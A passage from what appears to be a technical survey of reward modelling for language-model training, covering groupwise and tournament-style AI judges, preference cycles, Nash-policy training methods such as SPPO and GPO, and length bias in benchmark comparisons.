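These counts are minimums. For eight responses, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls, and scoring each response separately on five criteria takes 40. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, also mention a method that compares each response with a single reference response drawn from the group. This takes seven calls, but they note that its effect on performance hasn't been explicitly measured.

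The number of judge calls is a poor guide to training time. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies to write research reports, with different methods of judging the eight reports for each prompt. Training took 11 hours on average with separate scoring, 60 hours with one tournament per prompt and 89 hours when every pair was compared. Yet a tournament makes only seven calls per prompt, while three of the five separate-scoring methods make at least 40 because they judge each criterion in its own call.

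Part of the reason may be that each round of a tournament has to wait for the previous one, while separate scores can be computed at the same time. But each additional tournament added only three to five hours, so judging probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The policies may also have differed in how long their reports were or how many web searches they made.

### Ranking translations in one reading

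The Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM) is a judge for translation with 7 billion parameters. It reads the source text and up to four translations, then writes a comparison, a ranking and a score for each translation. Yang, Cheng and colleagues first trained it to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements of about 18,800 groups of Chinese–English translations. They then used reinforcement learning on the same data, with a reward made up of two parts:

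- the share of pairs that GRRM puts in the same order as Gemini, including ties
- a score for the gaps between translations, which gives each pair 1 point for an exact match with Gemini's gap, 0.6 if it is off by one, 0.2 if it is off by two and nothing otherwise, and averages the results.

Suppose Gemini scored three translations 9, 7 and 4, and GRRM scores them 9, 8 and 4. All three pairs are in the right order, which earns 1. One of the gaps between scores is exact and two are off by one, which earns 0.73, so the total is 1.73. If the written ranking contradicts the scores, the total is zero.

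The table shows how often GRRM and other judges put pairs of translations in the right order. A predicted tie counts as an error if the correct scores differ. The middle column averages results from five tests with human ratings, and the last column gives results on a challenge set of idioms, slang and specialist terms.

| Judge | Reads translations | Human-rated tests | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
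| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separately | 57.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Together | 66.4% | 88.9% |
| Trained judge with written scores | Separately | 50.6% | 38.4% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | Separately | 62.8% | 58.8% |
| GRRM | Together | 62.5% | 73.9% |

GRRM did far better than the trained judge that scored translations separately, but no better than the Bradley-Terry model on the human-rated tests. GRRM's higher overall average comes entirely from the challenge set, where each item has only two translations, one by a human expert and one by a machine. A pair preference model could make the same comparison. Two other translation evaluators that compare translations but don't write an analysis scored about 66%. This suggests that both the comparison and the analysis help, although the models differ in other ways.

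The comparison also exaggerates the disadvantage of separate scoring. The trained judge that scored translations separately learned from scores Gemini had given the same way, which agree less well with human ratings than Gemini's judgements of whole groups. GRRM and the Bradley-Terry model both learned from those group judgements. The Bradley-Terry model still scores each translation alone, so much of the benefit of reading translations together may come from better training labels. Judges that write whole-number scores are also at a disadvantage because they can produce ties, which a Bradley-Terry model almost never does.

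The human-rated tests may also be easier than real training. Yang, Cheng and colleagues included the translations with the highest and lowest human ratings in each test group. Translations sampled from a single policy may be much closer in quality.

### Can a judge score responses separately and still do well?

Song and colleagues used ordinary pairwise preferences to train a judge that scores each response alone. For each pair, the judge writes four evaluations of each response, and every evaluation ends in a score. An evaluation of the preferred response earns a reward if its score exceeds the other response's average score by a set margin, and an evaluation of the other response earns one if its score is far enough below the preferred response's average.

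They compared this method, Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM), with two others, using the same 21,000 pairs and 32-billion-parameter language model for all three. On average over two benchmarks, the Bradley-Terry model was 71.6% accurate, IRPM 77.1%, and a judge that read both responses together 77.7%. Separate scoring did almost as well as direct comparison when the judge could write an evaluation first. In a smaller version of IRPM, removing the written evaluation lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points.

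Averaging several scores per response also reduced ties. With one score per response, IRPM tied 8.2% of pairs and averaged 77.2% accuracy on four benchmarks. With two, it tied 2.3% and averaged 79.6%. With eight, it tied 0.5% and averaged 81.4%. But scoring eight responses eight times each takes 64 calls, more than twice as many as comparing all pairs once.

Song and colleagues also object that a groupwise judge's scores can shift when the group changes. As with joint scoring, this matters less for GRPO.

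### Ranking only the correct answers

If every response in a group is bad, a ranking still puts one of them first. Yang, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that GRRM may give a high score to the best of several poor translations. When answers can be checked, developers can avoid this by ranking only the correct responses.

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) applied this approach to questions about images. A rule-based verifier scores a response 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This can reward bad reasoning. For example, one response derived −11 but gave the correct final answer, 10. Jia and colleagues therefore used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare all the correct responses together and sort them into ranked tiers, with ties allowed. The judge receives only text, so it can detect contradictory reasoning but can't check a claim against the image.

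The method gives each correct response one point for every correct response ranked below it and half a point for every tie, then divides the total by the number of other correct responses. It then subtracts the average of these scores, so ranking moves reward between correct responses without adding any. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last. A scores 1, B and C score 0.5, and D scores 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 leaves A with 0.5, B and C with 0, and D with −0.5.

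| Response | Verifier | Ranking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four incorrect responses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average total is 0.5, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages D, even though its answer is correct. If all eight responses were correct and none were tied, four would fall below the average and become less likely.

Jia and colleagues also tested whether the rewards were stable. They sampled eight responses to each of 500 prompts and calculated the rewards four times with some randomness in the judge's output. The average variance was 0.026 when the judge scored responses separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together.

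That reduction may overstate the benefit of ranking, because incorrect responses always get a ranking reward of zero. If 60% of responses were correct and the average variance included the incorrect ones, it would fall from 0.026 to 0.016 even if the rewards for correct responses varied as much as before. Low variance also doesn't show that a judge is right, since a judge that made the same mistake every time would have a variance of zero.

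### Tournaments and partial comparisons

For each prompt, the policy writes eight research reports, which Tournament-GRPO shuffles and splits into pairs. A judge picks the better report in each pair using criteria written for that prompt, and the winners advance to the next round. Each report gets one point per round won, so the overall winner gets 3, the other finalist 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each, and the rest 0.

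One tournament gives a rough ranking. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the second-best report has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and getting no points. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the best report has a 20% chance of losing in the first round and a 51% chance of winning the tournament. If the same judge made all 28 comparisons, the best report would have only a 3% chance of winning fewer than half of its matchups, assuming independent errors.

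Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore run several tournaments and add up the points. They rescale the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and add a reward for following the required format. Three tournaments need 21 calls, which is still fewer than comparing all pairs, but more tournaments did not consistently produce better policies.

They also tried groups of four with two survivors, stopping when two reports remained. This takes three calls per tournament. Only one report is better than the second-best, so a judge that makes no errors always keeps the second-best, however the reports are grouped. But the two survivors get the same points, so a single tournament can't show which is better.

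NVIDIA used a different form of partial comparison to train Nemotron 3 Nano, a publicly released language model. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls to the judge. NVIDIA instead arranged the responses in a ring and compared each with the next, which took 16 calls. Each response appears first in one of its two comparisons and second in the other, to reduce position effects.

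In each comparison, the judge rates both responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. It also gives a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A response's base reward is the average of its two helpfulness ratings, and NVIDIA then adjusts this reward to favour shorter responses.

If the two helpfulness ratings are equal, the ranking score breaks the tie. The first response gains 3.5 minus the ranking score, and the second loses the same amount. Two responses rated 4 therefore end up with 4.5 and 3.5 if the ranking score is 3, or 5.5 and 2.5 if it is 2. The latter gap is the same as between ratings of 5 and 2.

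The judge compares each response with only two of the other 15, so the rewards are fair only if a rating of 4 means about the same thing in every comparison. If the judge rates a response lower when it is next to a strong one, the response's reward depends partly on its neighbors in the ring.

### What happens when ranks become rewards

A ranking shows which response is better but not by how much, so developers have to choose the gaps between rewards. If there are no ties, a reward that falls by the same amount with each rank is identical to a win rate, because the top response beats all the others, the next beats all but one, and so on. A reward of 1 divided by the rank favours the winner much more strongly. The table shows the rewards for eight responses after GRPO's normalisation. The tournament columns assume a single tournament that preserves the order.

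| Rank | Win rate | 1 / rank | Knockout in pairs | Groups of four, two survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.02 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 1.07 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.33 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.51 | −0.83 | −0.90 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.63 | −0.83 | −0.90 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.72 | −0.83 | −0.90 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −0.78 | −0.83 | −0.90 |

For the same ranking, training makes the third-best response more likely if the reward is its win rate, but slightly less likely if the reward is 1 divided by its rank. The choice may not matter much in practice. Jia and colleagues tried four ways of converting rankings into rewards, including these two, and the trained models' scores on the main measure differed by only 1.5 percentage points.

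None of these conversions can represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D. If the judge compares every pair, A, B and C each have two wins and get the same reward. A groupwise judge that has to give a strict ranking must put one of the three first, and the ranking doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary.

In a knockout tournament, whichever of the three responses in the cycle meets D in the first round goes on to win. Over many random draws, each wins a third of the time, so repeating the tournament gradually brings the three to a tie. With only two or three tournaments, the policy's reward depends partly on the luck of the draw.

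### How reliable are the judges?

AI judges can produce cycles when they compare responses in pairs, especially in large groups. Yu and colleagues report that earlier researchers tried to fix this with six prompt templates, but achieved only limited improvement.

Ranking a group in one reading hides this inconsistency but may not remove it, because the judge might rank the responses differently if they appeared in another order. The test with eight database queries in the previous section shows how large position effects can be in a list of that length, although the model tested wasn't trained as a groupwise judge.

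Tournament-GRPO (Yang, Chen and colleagues) shuffles the responses before each round so that no response always benefits from its position. Small groups also keep the lists short. The experiments compared different group sizes and numbers of tournaments, but not shuffled and unshuffled responses, so they don't show how much shuffling helps.

The main concern with GRRM is group size. Yang, Cheng and colleagues warn that its accuracy may fall for groups much larger than the four translations it was trained on, and they used groups of four when training policies with it. They argue that this isn't a serious limitation because research has found that small groups with larger batches work about as well as large groups.

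Repeated judging reduces only errors that change from one comparison to the next. The judge in Tournament-GRPO ran at a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness, so repeating a tournament mainly averages over different draws and positions. A judge that favours long reports regardless of position will favour them in every tournament. Yang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tournaments don't eliminate the judge's errors.

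## What should a policy be trained towards when no single score exists?

Developers who train a policy on reward-model scores want it to produce the response with the highest score. No response deserves the highest score in the earlier example with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%. Of all the annotators, 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, so for every response, a majority prefers one of the others. A pair preference model or GPM can predict all three majorities, but that doesn't give the developer a single score to maximise.

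Developers can instead train towards a target from game theory, the policy that does best against other policies. They can look for such a policy even when no single response beats all the others, because a policy can vary its responses.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Suppose two policies answer the same prompt and a randomly drawn person picks the response they prefer. The win rate of policy π against policy π′ is the average preference probability over the responses they produce:

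P(π over π′) = average of P(y over y′), with y drawn from π and y′ drawn from π′

If both policies produce the same response, each gets half a win. The Nash policy is the one with the highest win rate against its hardest opponent.

This win rate is never below one half. Let v be the highest win rate that a policy can guarantee against every opponent. Both sides choose from the same policies, so the opponent can also guarantee itself v, which leaves the first side with at most 1 − v. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem states that the highest win rate one side can guarantee equals the lowest that the other side can hold it to. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v is one half.

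A candidate policy only needs to be tested against opponents that always give the same response, because its win rate against any other opponent is an average of those results. For example, suppose a policy produces each response a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors with equally strong preferences. Against an opponent that always plays rock, its paper wins as often as its scissors lose, and its rock ties, so its win rate is one half. The same holds against paper and scissors.

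The 40%, 35% and 25% groups produce a cycle with unequal margins. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C under the Nash policy. If the policy uses all three responses, each must win exactly half the time against the policy. A's win rate is 15 percentage points above half against B and 10 below half against C, so 0.15b = 0.10c. B's is 15 points below half against A and 25 above half against C, so 0.15a = 0.25c. The solution is 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C.

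Pásztor and colleagues give the general formula for this kind of cycle: each response's probability under the Nash policy is one minus twice the share of people who rank it second. More people rank B first than rank C first, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally sampled pairs scores B highest, but the Nash policy gives B the lowest probability.

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the Nash policy always gives the same response if a Condorcet winner exists, and otherwise mixes at least three. It can't mix just two, because an opponent that always gave the stronger one would win more than half the time. They see this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but if 51% of people rank A first and 49% can't stand it, A is a Condorcet winner and the Nash policy produces only A. They also prove that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows.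 Like their theorem on cycles, this result applies to majorities among a fixed number of labelers, not to the population as a whole.

### The same rule in voting theory

Voting theorists call the Nash policy a maximal lottery and have studied it since the 1960s as a way to choose a winner at random when majorities conflict. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the Nash policy and the maximal lottery are the same if people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random. The lottery is attractive partly because exact copies of a response share its probability. If rock-paper-scissors had two identical papers, the policy could produce each paper a sixth of the time, and would still produce rock and scissors a third of the time each.

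Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the rule on a prompt that asks for a favourite colour. In their imaginary population, 60% of people rank the colours blue, red, green and 40% rank them red, green, blue. Population 1 in the section on context effects has the same preferences, with letters instead of colours, so a Bradley-Terry model scores red 0.31 above blue although most people prefer blue. The researchers sampled 2,048 comparisons and fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They trained one policy on a reward model and the other by self-play, which rewards a response for beating other responses from the same policy.

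| Preferences | Policy trained on a reward model | Policy trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and red only | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Blue, red and green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| Cycle among the three colours | Always green | About a third each |

Adding green reversed the reward-trained policy's choice but not the self-play policy's, even though nobody had changed their mind about blue and red. In the cycle, the reward-trained policy's preference for green was arbitrary, because the three colours had the same average win rate.

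The experiment confirms that both training methods reach the outcomes that theory predicts when a policy has three one-word answers and the comparisons cover every pair. It also adds an option that the lottery never picks, but this is the easy case, because removing such an option can't change the lottery. Adding an option that completes a cycle can change it. With only A and B available, the lottery for the 40%, 35% and 25% groups picks A every time. Adding C raises B's share from zero to 20%, although people's preferences between A and B haven't changed.

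### Learning the Nash policy

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training language models towards the Nash policy. The method, NLHF, first trains a pairwise preference model on human or AI judgements. For each prompt, the policy and an opponent then each write a response. The policy's reward is the preference model's probability that the policy's response wins.

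The choice of opponent matters a great deal. The simplest opponent is the current policy itself. A standard algorithm for such games, multiplicative weights, makes each response more likely according to how well it does against that policy:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × win rate against the current policy)

Here η is the step size. In an equal-strength cycle, a policy that mostly produces rock makes paper successful, so paper becomes common, which makes scissors successful, and so on. Every exact step takes the policy slightly further, as measured by KL divergence, from the Nash policy of producing each option one third of the time. The average of the policies over many rounds approaches the Nash policy if the steps are small, but using that average would mean storing every past model and picking one at random for each response.

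Munos and colleagues tried two other opponents. Nash-EMA uses a network whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters. Nash-MD combines the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities. If the current policy produces A 80% of the time and the reference policy produces it 50% of the time, with B as the only alternative, a combination that weights them equally produces A 67% of the time. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Calandriello and colleagues describe the mixing parameter as ranging from pure self-play at 0 to a fixed opponent at 1.

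NLHF also penalises both sides for moving away from the reference policy. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the solution of this penalised game in a form equivalent to:

π(y) ∝ reference probability of y × exp(P(y over π) / β)

This is the RLHF solution from the first section with a win rate in place of the score. Because π appears on both sides, the rewards depend on the policy itself. In the three-group example, with equal reference probabilities for A, B and C and β = 0.1, the penalty changes their probabilities from 50%, 20% and 30% to about 44%, 32% and 24%. An opponent that always gives A would beat this policy about 52% of the time.

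Munos and colleagues point out another advantage of NLHF. A Bradley-Terry model can reverse its order of two responses depending on which pairs annotators compare. With unlimited data, a pair preference model avoids this because its best prediction for each pair is the true preference probability, however often that pair appears. But when data is limited, the network has to generalise to pairs it has rarely seen, so the choice of pairs still matters.

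They also argue that the Nash policy changes smoothly as the population changes. This holds in a nearly balanced cycle, where moving 1% of people to another group can switch a reward-trained policy from always giving one response to always giving a different one, but changes the Nash probabilities by only about a percentage point. In other cases the Nash policy can jump too. If the three groups make up 49.9%, 30% and 20.1% of people, it produces A 59.8% of the time and C 40%. If 0.2% of people then move from the second group to the first, A becomes a Condorcet winner and the Nash policy always produces it. A KL penalty makes the jumps in both policies more gradual.

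### Against a fixed opponent, each response has one score

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned multiplicative weights into a practical training method called SPPO. In each round, the policy writes several responses to every prompt, and PairRM compares them in pairs. A response's average result against the group estimates its win rate against the current policy. Fine-tuning then minimises:

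(log(new probability / old probability) − η × (win rate − ½))²

The exact update also needs a correction that makes the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one. Nobody can compute this correction, so SPPO uses the value it would have if every win rate were one half. This approximation is accurate when η is small. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes SPPO as a special case of NLHF where the current policy is its own reference.

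Against a given opponent, each response's win rate is a single number, like a reward. The table shows this win rate for the three groups.

| Opponent's mix of A, B and C | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 52% | 53% | 45% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 51% | 41% | 56% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 44% | 69% | 49% |
| 50%, 20%, 30% (Nash policy) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

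An ordinary reward model could learn the win rates in any one row exactly, but no single reward model can reproduce all the rows, because the best response changes with the opponent. The cycle therefore affects training only when the policy changes enough between rounds to reorder the responses. During one round, SPPO optimises a Borda score measured against the policy's own responses, and so does GRPO when it uses win rates within a group as rewards.

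Even without preference cycles, win rates and average Bradley-Terry scores can rank policies differently, because a win rate can't exceed 100% however large the gap in scores. Suppose preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. One policy's responses always score 1, while another's score 10 30% of the time and −1 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 2.3, but loses 62% of comparisons with the first. Without a KL penalty, and with a network that can learn any policy, maximizing either win rate or average score leads to the highest-scoring response. In real training the two objectives can lead to different policies, so if a Nash method does better than a reward model, cycles may not be the reason.

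General Preference Optimization (GPO), the training method that accompanies GPM, replaces the win rate with the average of GPM's log-odds scores, which can change how responses rank. For example, a response that wins 99% of the time against one opponent and 20% against another has an average win rate of about 60%, so SPPO ranks it below a response that wins 70% against both. GPO ranks the first response higher because its average log odds are 1.60, compared with 0.85 for the second. GPO therefore trains the policy towards the equilibrium of a slightly different game, which for the three groups is 52%, 19% and 29%.

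Other methods change the training target further. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's margins are poorly calibrated and adjusts them for how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also aims to approximate the Nash policy, but Wu, Sun and colleagues note that its practical version trains with the DPO loss, which brings back the Bradley-Terry formula.

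### Several opponents, a second player and separate dimensions

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* that training against one opponent at a time causes oscillation and narrow exploration. Their method, MNPO, trains the policy against several opponents, such as earlier versions of itself, and scores each response by its average win rate against them. This average equals the win rate against a single opponent that picks one of them at random, so the extra players make the opponent change more gradually, as in Nash-EMA, but don't create a new kind of target. The paper's definition of the game allows a judge that compares one response with a whole group at once, which could express context effects, but the training update uses only pairwise win rates. Another version of MNPO gives different opponents different judges.

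In Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback, Pásztor and colleagues have the players move in turn. A leader writes a response, and a follower reads it and writes a reply meant to beat it. One language model can play both roles, with the follower's prompt asking it to improve the previous answer. The leader picks the response that does best against the strongest reply to it. For the three groups, A wins 40% of the time against its strongest reply, B wins 35% and C wins 25%, so the leader always gives A and the follower answers with C. The leader no longer needs to randomise, but its response loses to the follower's by 60 to 40.

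Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the follower also helps individual users who ask for another answer. Suppose the three groups are equally large and a user likes A best. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three include it 70%. A leader and follower produce A within two answers 67% of the time and always within three. But an assistant that drew from the Nash policy without repeating an answer would do equally well. In a cycle, repeated requests for improvement also never reach a final answer, because they lead from A to C to B and back to A.

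In General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), Umer and colleagues keep GRPO but change how it combines preferences. GPRL treats each of GPM's pairs of numbers as a separate dimension. For each dimension, it averages a response's scores against the rest of the group and normalises these averages across the group. It then adds the dimensions together using GPM's weights. Suppose three responses average 0.6, 0 and −0.6 on one dimension and −0.03, 0.06 and −0.03 on another, with equal weights. Adding the raw averages would rank the first response highest, but normalising them before adding gives totals of 0.52, 1.41 and −1.93, so the second response ranks highest.

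Normalisation stops a dimension from dominating because its numbers are large, but it also magnifies tiny differences that may be noise. GPRL therefore monitors each dimension's share of the variation between responses. If the shares drift too far from their starting values, a controller reduces the weight of the dimensions whose shares have grown and increases the KL penalty. Umer and colleagues prove that GPRL rejects a policy that exploits one dimension if its weighted losses on the others exceed its gain. This is true of any weighted sum, and the proof doesn't show how often the condition holds. GPRL also averages over the group before updating the policy, so a perfectly balanced cycle within one dimension gives every response an average of zero and has no effect on training.

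### What the convergence theorems assume

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures a policy's distance from the Nash policy by its duality gap. In the game without a penalty, the gap is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate against the policy exceeds one half. For the three groups, always giving B has a gap of 0.30, since A beats it 65% of the time. The penalised solution with β = 0.1 has a gap of about 0.05. The table lists the number of rounds that several algorithms need to reach a gap of δ, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. MPO, ONPO and EGPO are later algorithms for the same game.

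| Algorithm | Rounds needed | Policy that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1/δ² | Average over rounds |
| MPO | 1/δ² | Final policy |
| ONPO | 1/δ | Average over rounds |
| EGPO | 1/δ | Final policy |
| OMWU | log(1/δ), after an initial phase | Final policy |

For a gap δ of 0.01, 1/δ² is 10,000 and 1/δ is 100. SPPO and GPO normally run for three rounds, so we can conclude little from these theorems about the policies that people actually train with them. Nash-MD's final policy converges too, but to the solution of the penalised game, and the proof is for a policy stored as a table with a separate probability for every response. MNPO has a guarantee only for the average policy, and only when all the opponents share one judge. Stackelberg learning's guarantee also covers only the average policy. Umer and colleagues give no guarantee for GPRL's controller and warn that poor settings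 could make it oscillate.

Chen and colleagues' own result concerns the last row of the table, Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Update, which chooses each step by assuming that the opponent will repeat its latest policy. The proof requires a Nash policy that gives every possible response a positive probability, so every response must win exactly half the time against that policy. This is reasonable for rock-paper-scissors but not for a language model, which can also produce gibberish that loses to nearly everything.

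Most of these results also assume that the preference probabilities are known. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that has to learn them by comparing its own responses. In one constructed case, the number of samples a standard method needs grows exponentially with 1/β, because the policy rarely produces the responses it most needs to learn about. With β = 0.01, the paper's bound implies that about 9 billion samples would still leave at least a 50% chance of a large gap. With β = 0.1 the bound is trivial, and ordinary problems may be far easier than this one. A similar result holds for DPO under the Bradley-Terry model, so cycles aren't the cause.

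The proposed remedy adds a second policy that searches for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game, along with a term that keeps the main policy close to its own recent responses. This removes the exponential growth if, among other conditions, the set of possible policies is finite and contains the Nash policy.

### Is an unbeaten policy what people want?

Pásztor and colleagues object that random answers are undesirable where consistency matters. If two patients ask the same medical question, it is hard to justify giving them different advice on the grounds that annotators' preferences formed a cycle. When someone asks for a poem, variety does little harm and may be welcome. Language models usually sample their responses anyway, but the Nash policy may need to alternate between answers that differ substantially in content, not just in wording.

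The guarantee also applies to the policy as a whole, but each user sees only one response. If that response is A, 60% of people would prefer C. Being unbeaten on average matters most when the policy has a real opponent, such as a rival company's model in a head-to-head comparison, and there is no opponent when a user asks a question and reads the reply.

A more serious weakness is that the Nash policy doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one response to another. In the example of the college-applications chatbot, mentioning the Pell Grant slightly annoys 80% of users and greatly helps the other 20%. If the only choice is whether to mention it, the Nash policy always leaves it out, as a Bradley-Terry model's top-scoring response would. Using preference probabilities directly doesn't help, because they measure how many people prefer a response, not how much it helps them.

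Horwitz and colleagues raise a related objection, that an average win rate hides bad outcomes. One response might win 60% of the time against each of an opponent's responses, while another wins 85% of the time against two-thirds of them and 10% against the rest. Both average 60%. Their risk-sensitive version of the game favours the first response because it gives more weight to the worst results. However, another policy may beat the game's solution on average. They show that a single policy can still learn this solution through self-play. The method can also give extra weight to badly served groups of annotators, provided the preference model has data on which group each judgement comes from.

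Finally, all of these methods depend on an accurate preference model, and a small error can change the target completely. If the model estimates that 49% of people prefer C to A, when the true figure is 60%, A becomes a Condorcet winner and the trained policy always gives A. The policy can also learn to exploit responses that the model overrates, as it can with an ordinary reward model. Comparing every pair of responses also takes a lot of computation. GPM avoids most of it, but its estimates still have to be accurate near 50%, where annotators disagree most and each judgement tells us least about which side has the majority.

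## Do these alternatives produce better-aligned policies?

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark doesn't always train a better policy. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the Bradley-Terry model built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90.6% on RewardBench, and the one built on Gemma-2B averaged 74.9%. But when reward models of these two sizes were used to train policies with GPO, the smaller model's policy won 44.2% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo after three rounds, while the larger model's policy won 38.6%. The accuracy gains of GPM and joint scoring therefore don't show which reward trains better policies. Finding out requires training policies with each kind of reward and comparing the results.

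AI judges scored the open-ended answers in all the policy comparisons below, so "better" means rated higher by GPT-4 or a similar model. People may rate the answers differently.

### GPM wins more comparisons with longer answers

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with SPPO or GPO, using either a Bradley-Terry model or a GPM for the rewards. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 general prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's response with a reference response that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The table shows the results after the third round.

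| Training | Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.34% | 23.07% | 1,959 |
| SPPO | 2B Bradley-Terry | 42.12% | 40.01% | 2,136 |
| SPPO | 2B GPM | 45.61% | 36.06% | 2,498 |
| SPPO | 8B Bradley-Terry | 40.92% | 42.55% | 1,948 |
| SPPO | 8B GPM | 41.64% | 39.45% | 2,385 |
| GPO | 2B Bradley-Terry | 44.20% | 42.21% | 2,151 |
| GPO | 2B GPM | 48.25% | 37.74% | 2,582 |
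| GPO | 8B Bradley-Terry | 38.56% | 40.37% | 1,969 |
| GPO | 8B GPM | 41.54% | 38.98% | 3,249 |

GPM has a higher raw win rate than Bradley-Terry in all four pairs, but a lower length-controlled rate. Across all rounds, GPM has a higher raw rate and longer answers in all 12 comparisons, but a higher length-controlled rate in only two, both after the first round. The paper's claim that GPM consistently outperforms Bradley-Terry here is about the raw rate.

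The two measures disagree because AI judges tend to favour long answers. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A policy that learns only to write longer answers than the reference raises its raw win rate from 50% to 60%. To correct for this, AlpacaEval fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long. In this example, the corrected rate stays at 50%. In the 2B GPO runs, GPM gained 4.1 points on the raw rate and lost 4.5 on the corrected one, so the judge's preference for length is enough to explain the extra wins.

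The correction can be unfair to a policy whose answers are longer because they are more informative, since the regression can't separate useful detail from padding. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* makes this argument and suggests that GPM may be better at recognising answers that deal with several parts of a request. That is possible, but other results in the paper count against it. In the last round of GPO with the 8B GPM, the average answer length rose from 2,115 to 3,249, while the raw win rate, which doesn't include the correction, fell from 42.80% to 41.54%.

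In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-turn conversations on a 10-point scale. The benchmark does not correct for length, so it should favour GPM if the extra length is useful. After three rounds of GPO, the policy trained with the 2B GPM scored 8.12, and the one trained with the 2B Bradley-Terry model scored 8.25. With the 8B models, the scores were 7.54 and 8.26. The policy scored 8.03 before this training, so GPO with the 8B GPM lowered its score.

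However, the 2B GPM did better than Bradley-Terry in the first two rounds of GPO. MT-Bench scores also aren't very stable. For what appear to be the same two 8B policies, Umer and colleagues list 8.03 with GPM and 7.87 with Bradley-Terry, which reverses the order. Differences of a few tenths of a point on 80 conversations are therefore weak evidence for either reward model.

The researchers also tried to control length during training by dividing the change in a response's log probability by its length. This didn't make answers shorter. After one round with the 2B models, GPM's answers averaged 2,112 in length, compared with 2,102 after a round of ordinary GPO. The length-controlled win rates, as judged by GPT-4o mini, were 10 points lower than with ordinary GPO for GPM and 8 points lower for Bradley-Terry, which left the two almost identical at 45.55% and 45.51%.

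Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o mini as the judge changed the scores far more than replacing the reward model did. For example, the raw win rate of the 2B Bradley-Terry policy after three rounds of GPO rose from 44.20% to 71.68%. In the third round, GPM was still ahead on all four raw win rates and behind on all four corrected ones, although one of those gaps was only 0.12 points.

It isn't clear why GPM leads to longer answers. GPM may have learned a stronger preference for length from its training data, or it may move the policy further in each round, because GPO doesn't normalise the scores and a wider spread of scores produces larger updates. The paper compares policies after equal numbers of rounds, so a policy trained on more widely spread scores effectively gets more training. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model would remove that difference.

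### A larger gain from the same kind of reward model

Umer and colleagues started from the same policy and also used GPM, but got much better results. Their method, GPRL, normalises each of GPM's pairs of numbers separately before adding them up, and reduces the weight of any pair that starts to dominate. The baseline is GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same preference data. The table also includes SimPO, which needs no reward model. Like DPO, it trains the policy directly on comparisons, but it scores a response by its average log probability per token. WildBench has 1,024 requests from real users and scores answers out of 100.

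| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 40.50% | 44.70% | 1,825 | 8.03 | 37.05 |
| GRPO, 2B Bradley-Terry | 38.21% | 39.87% | 1,925 | – | – |
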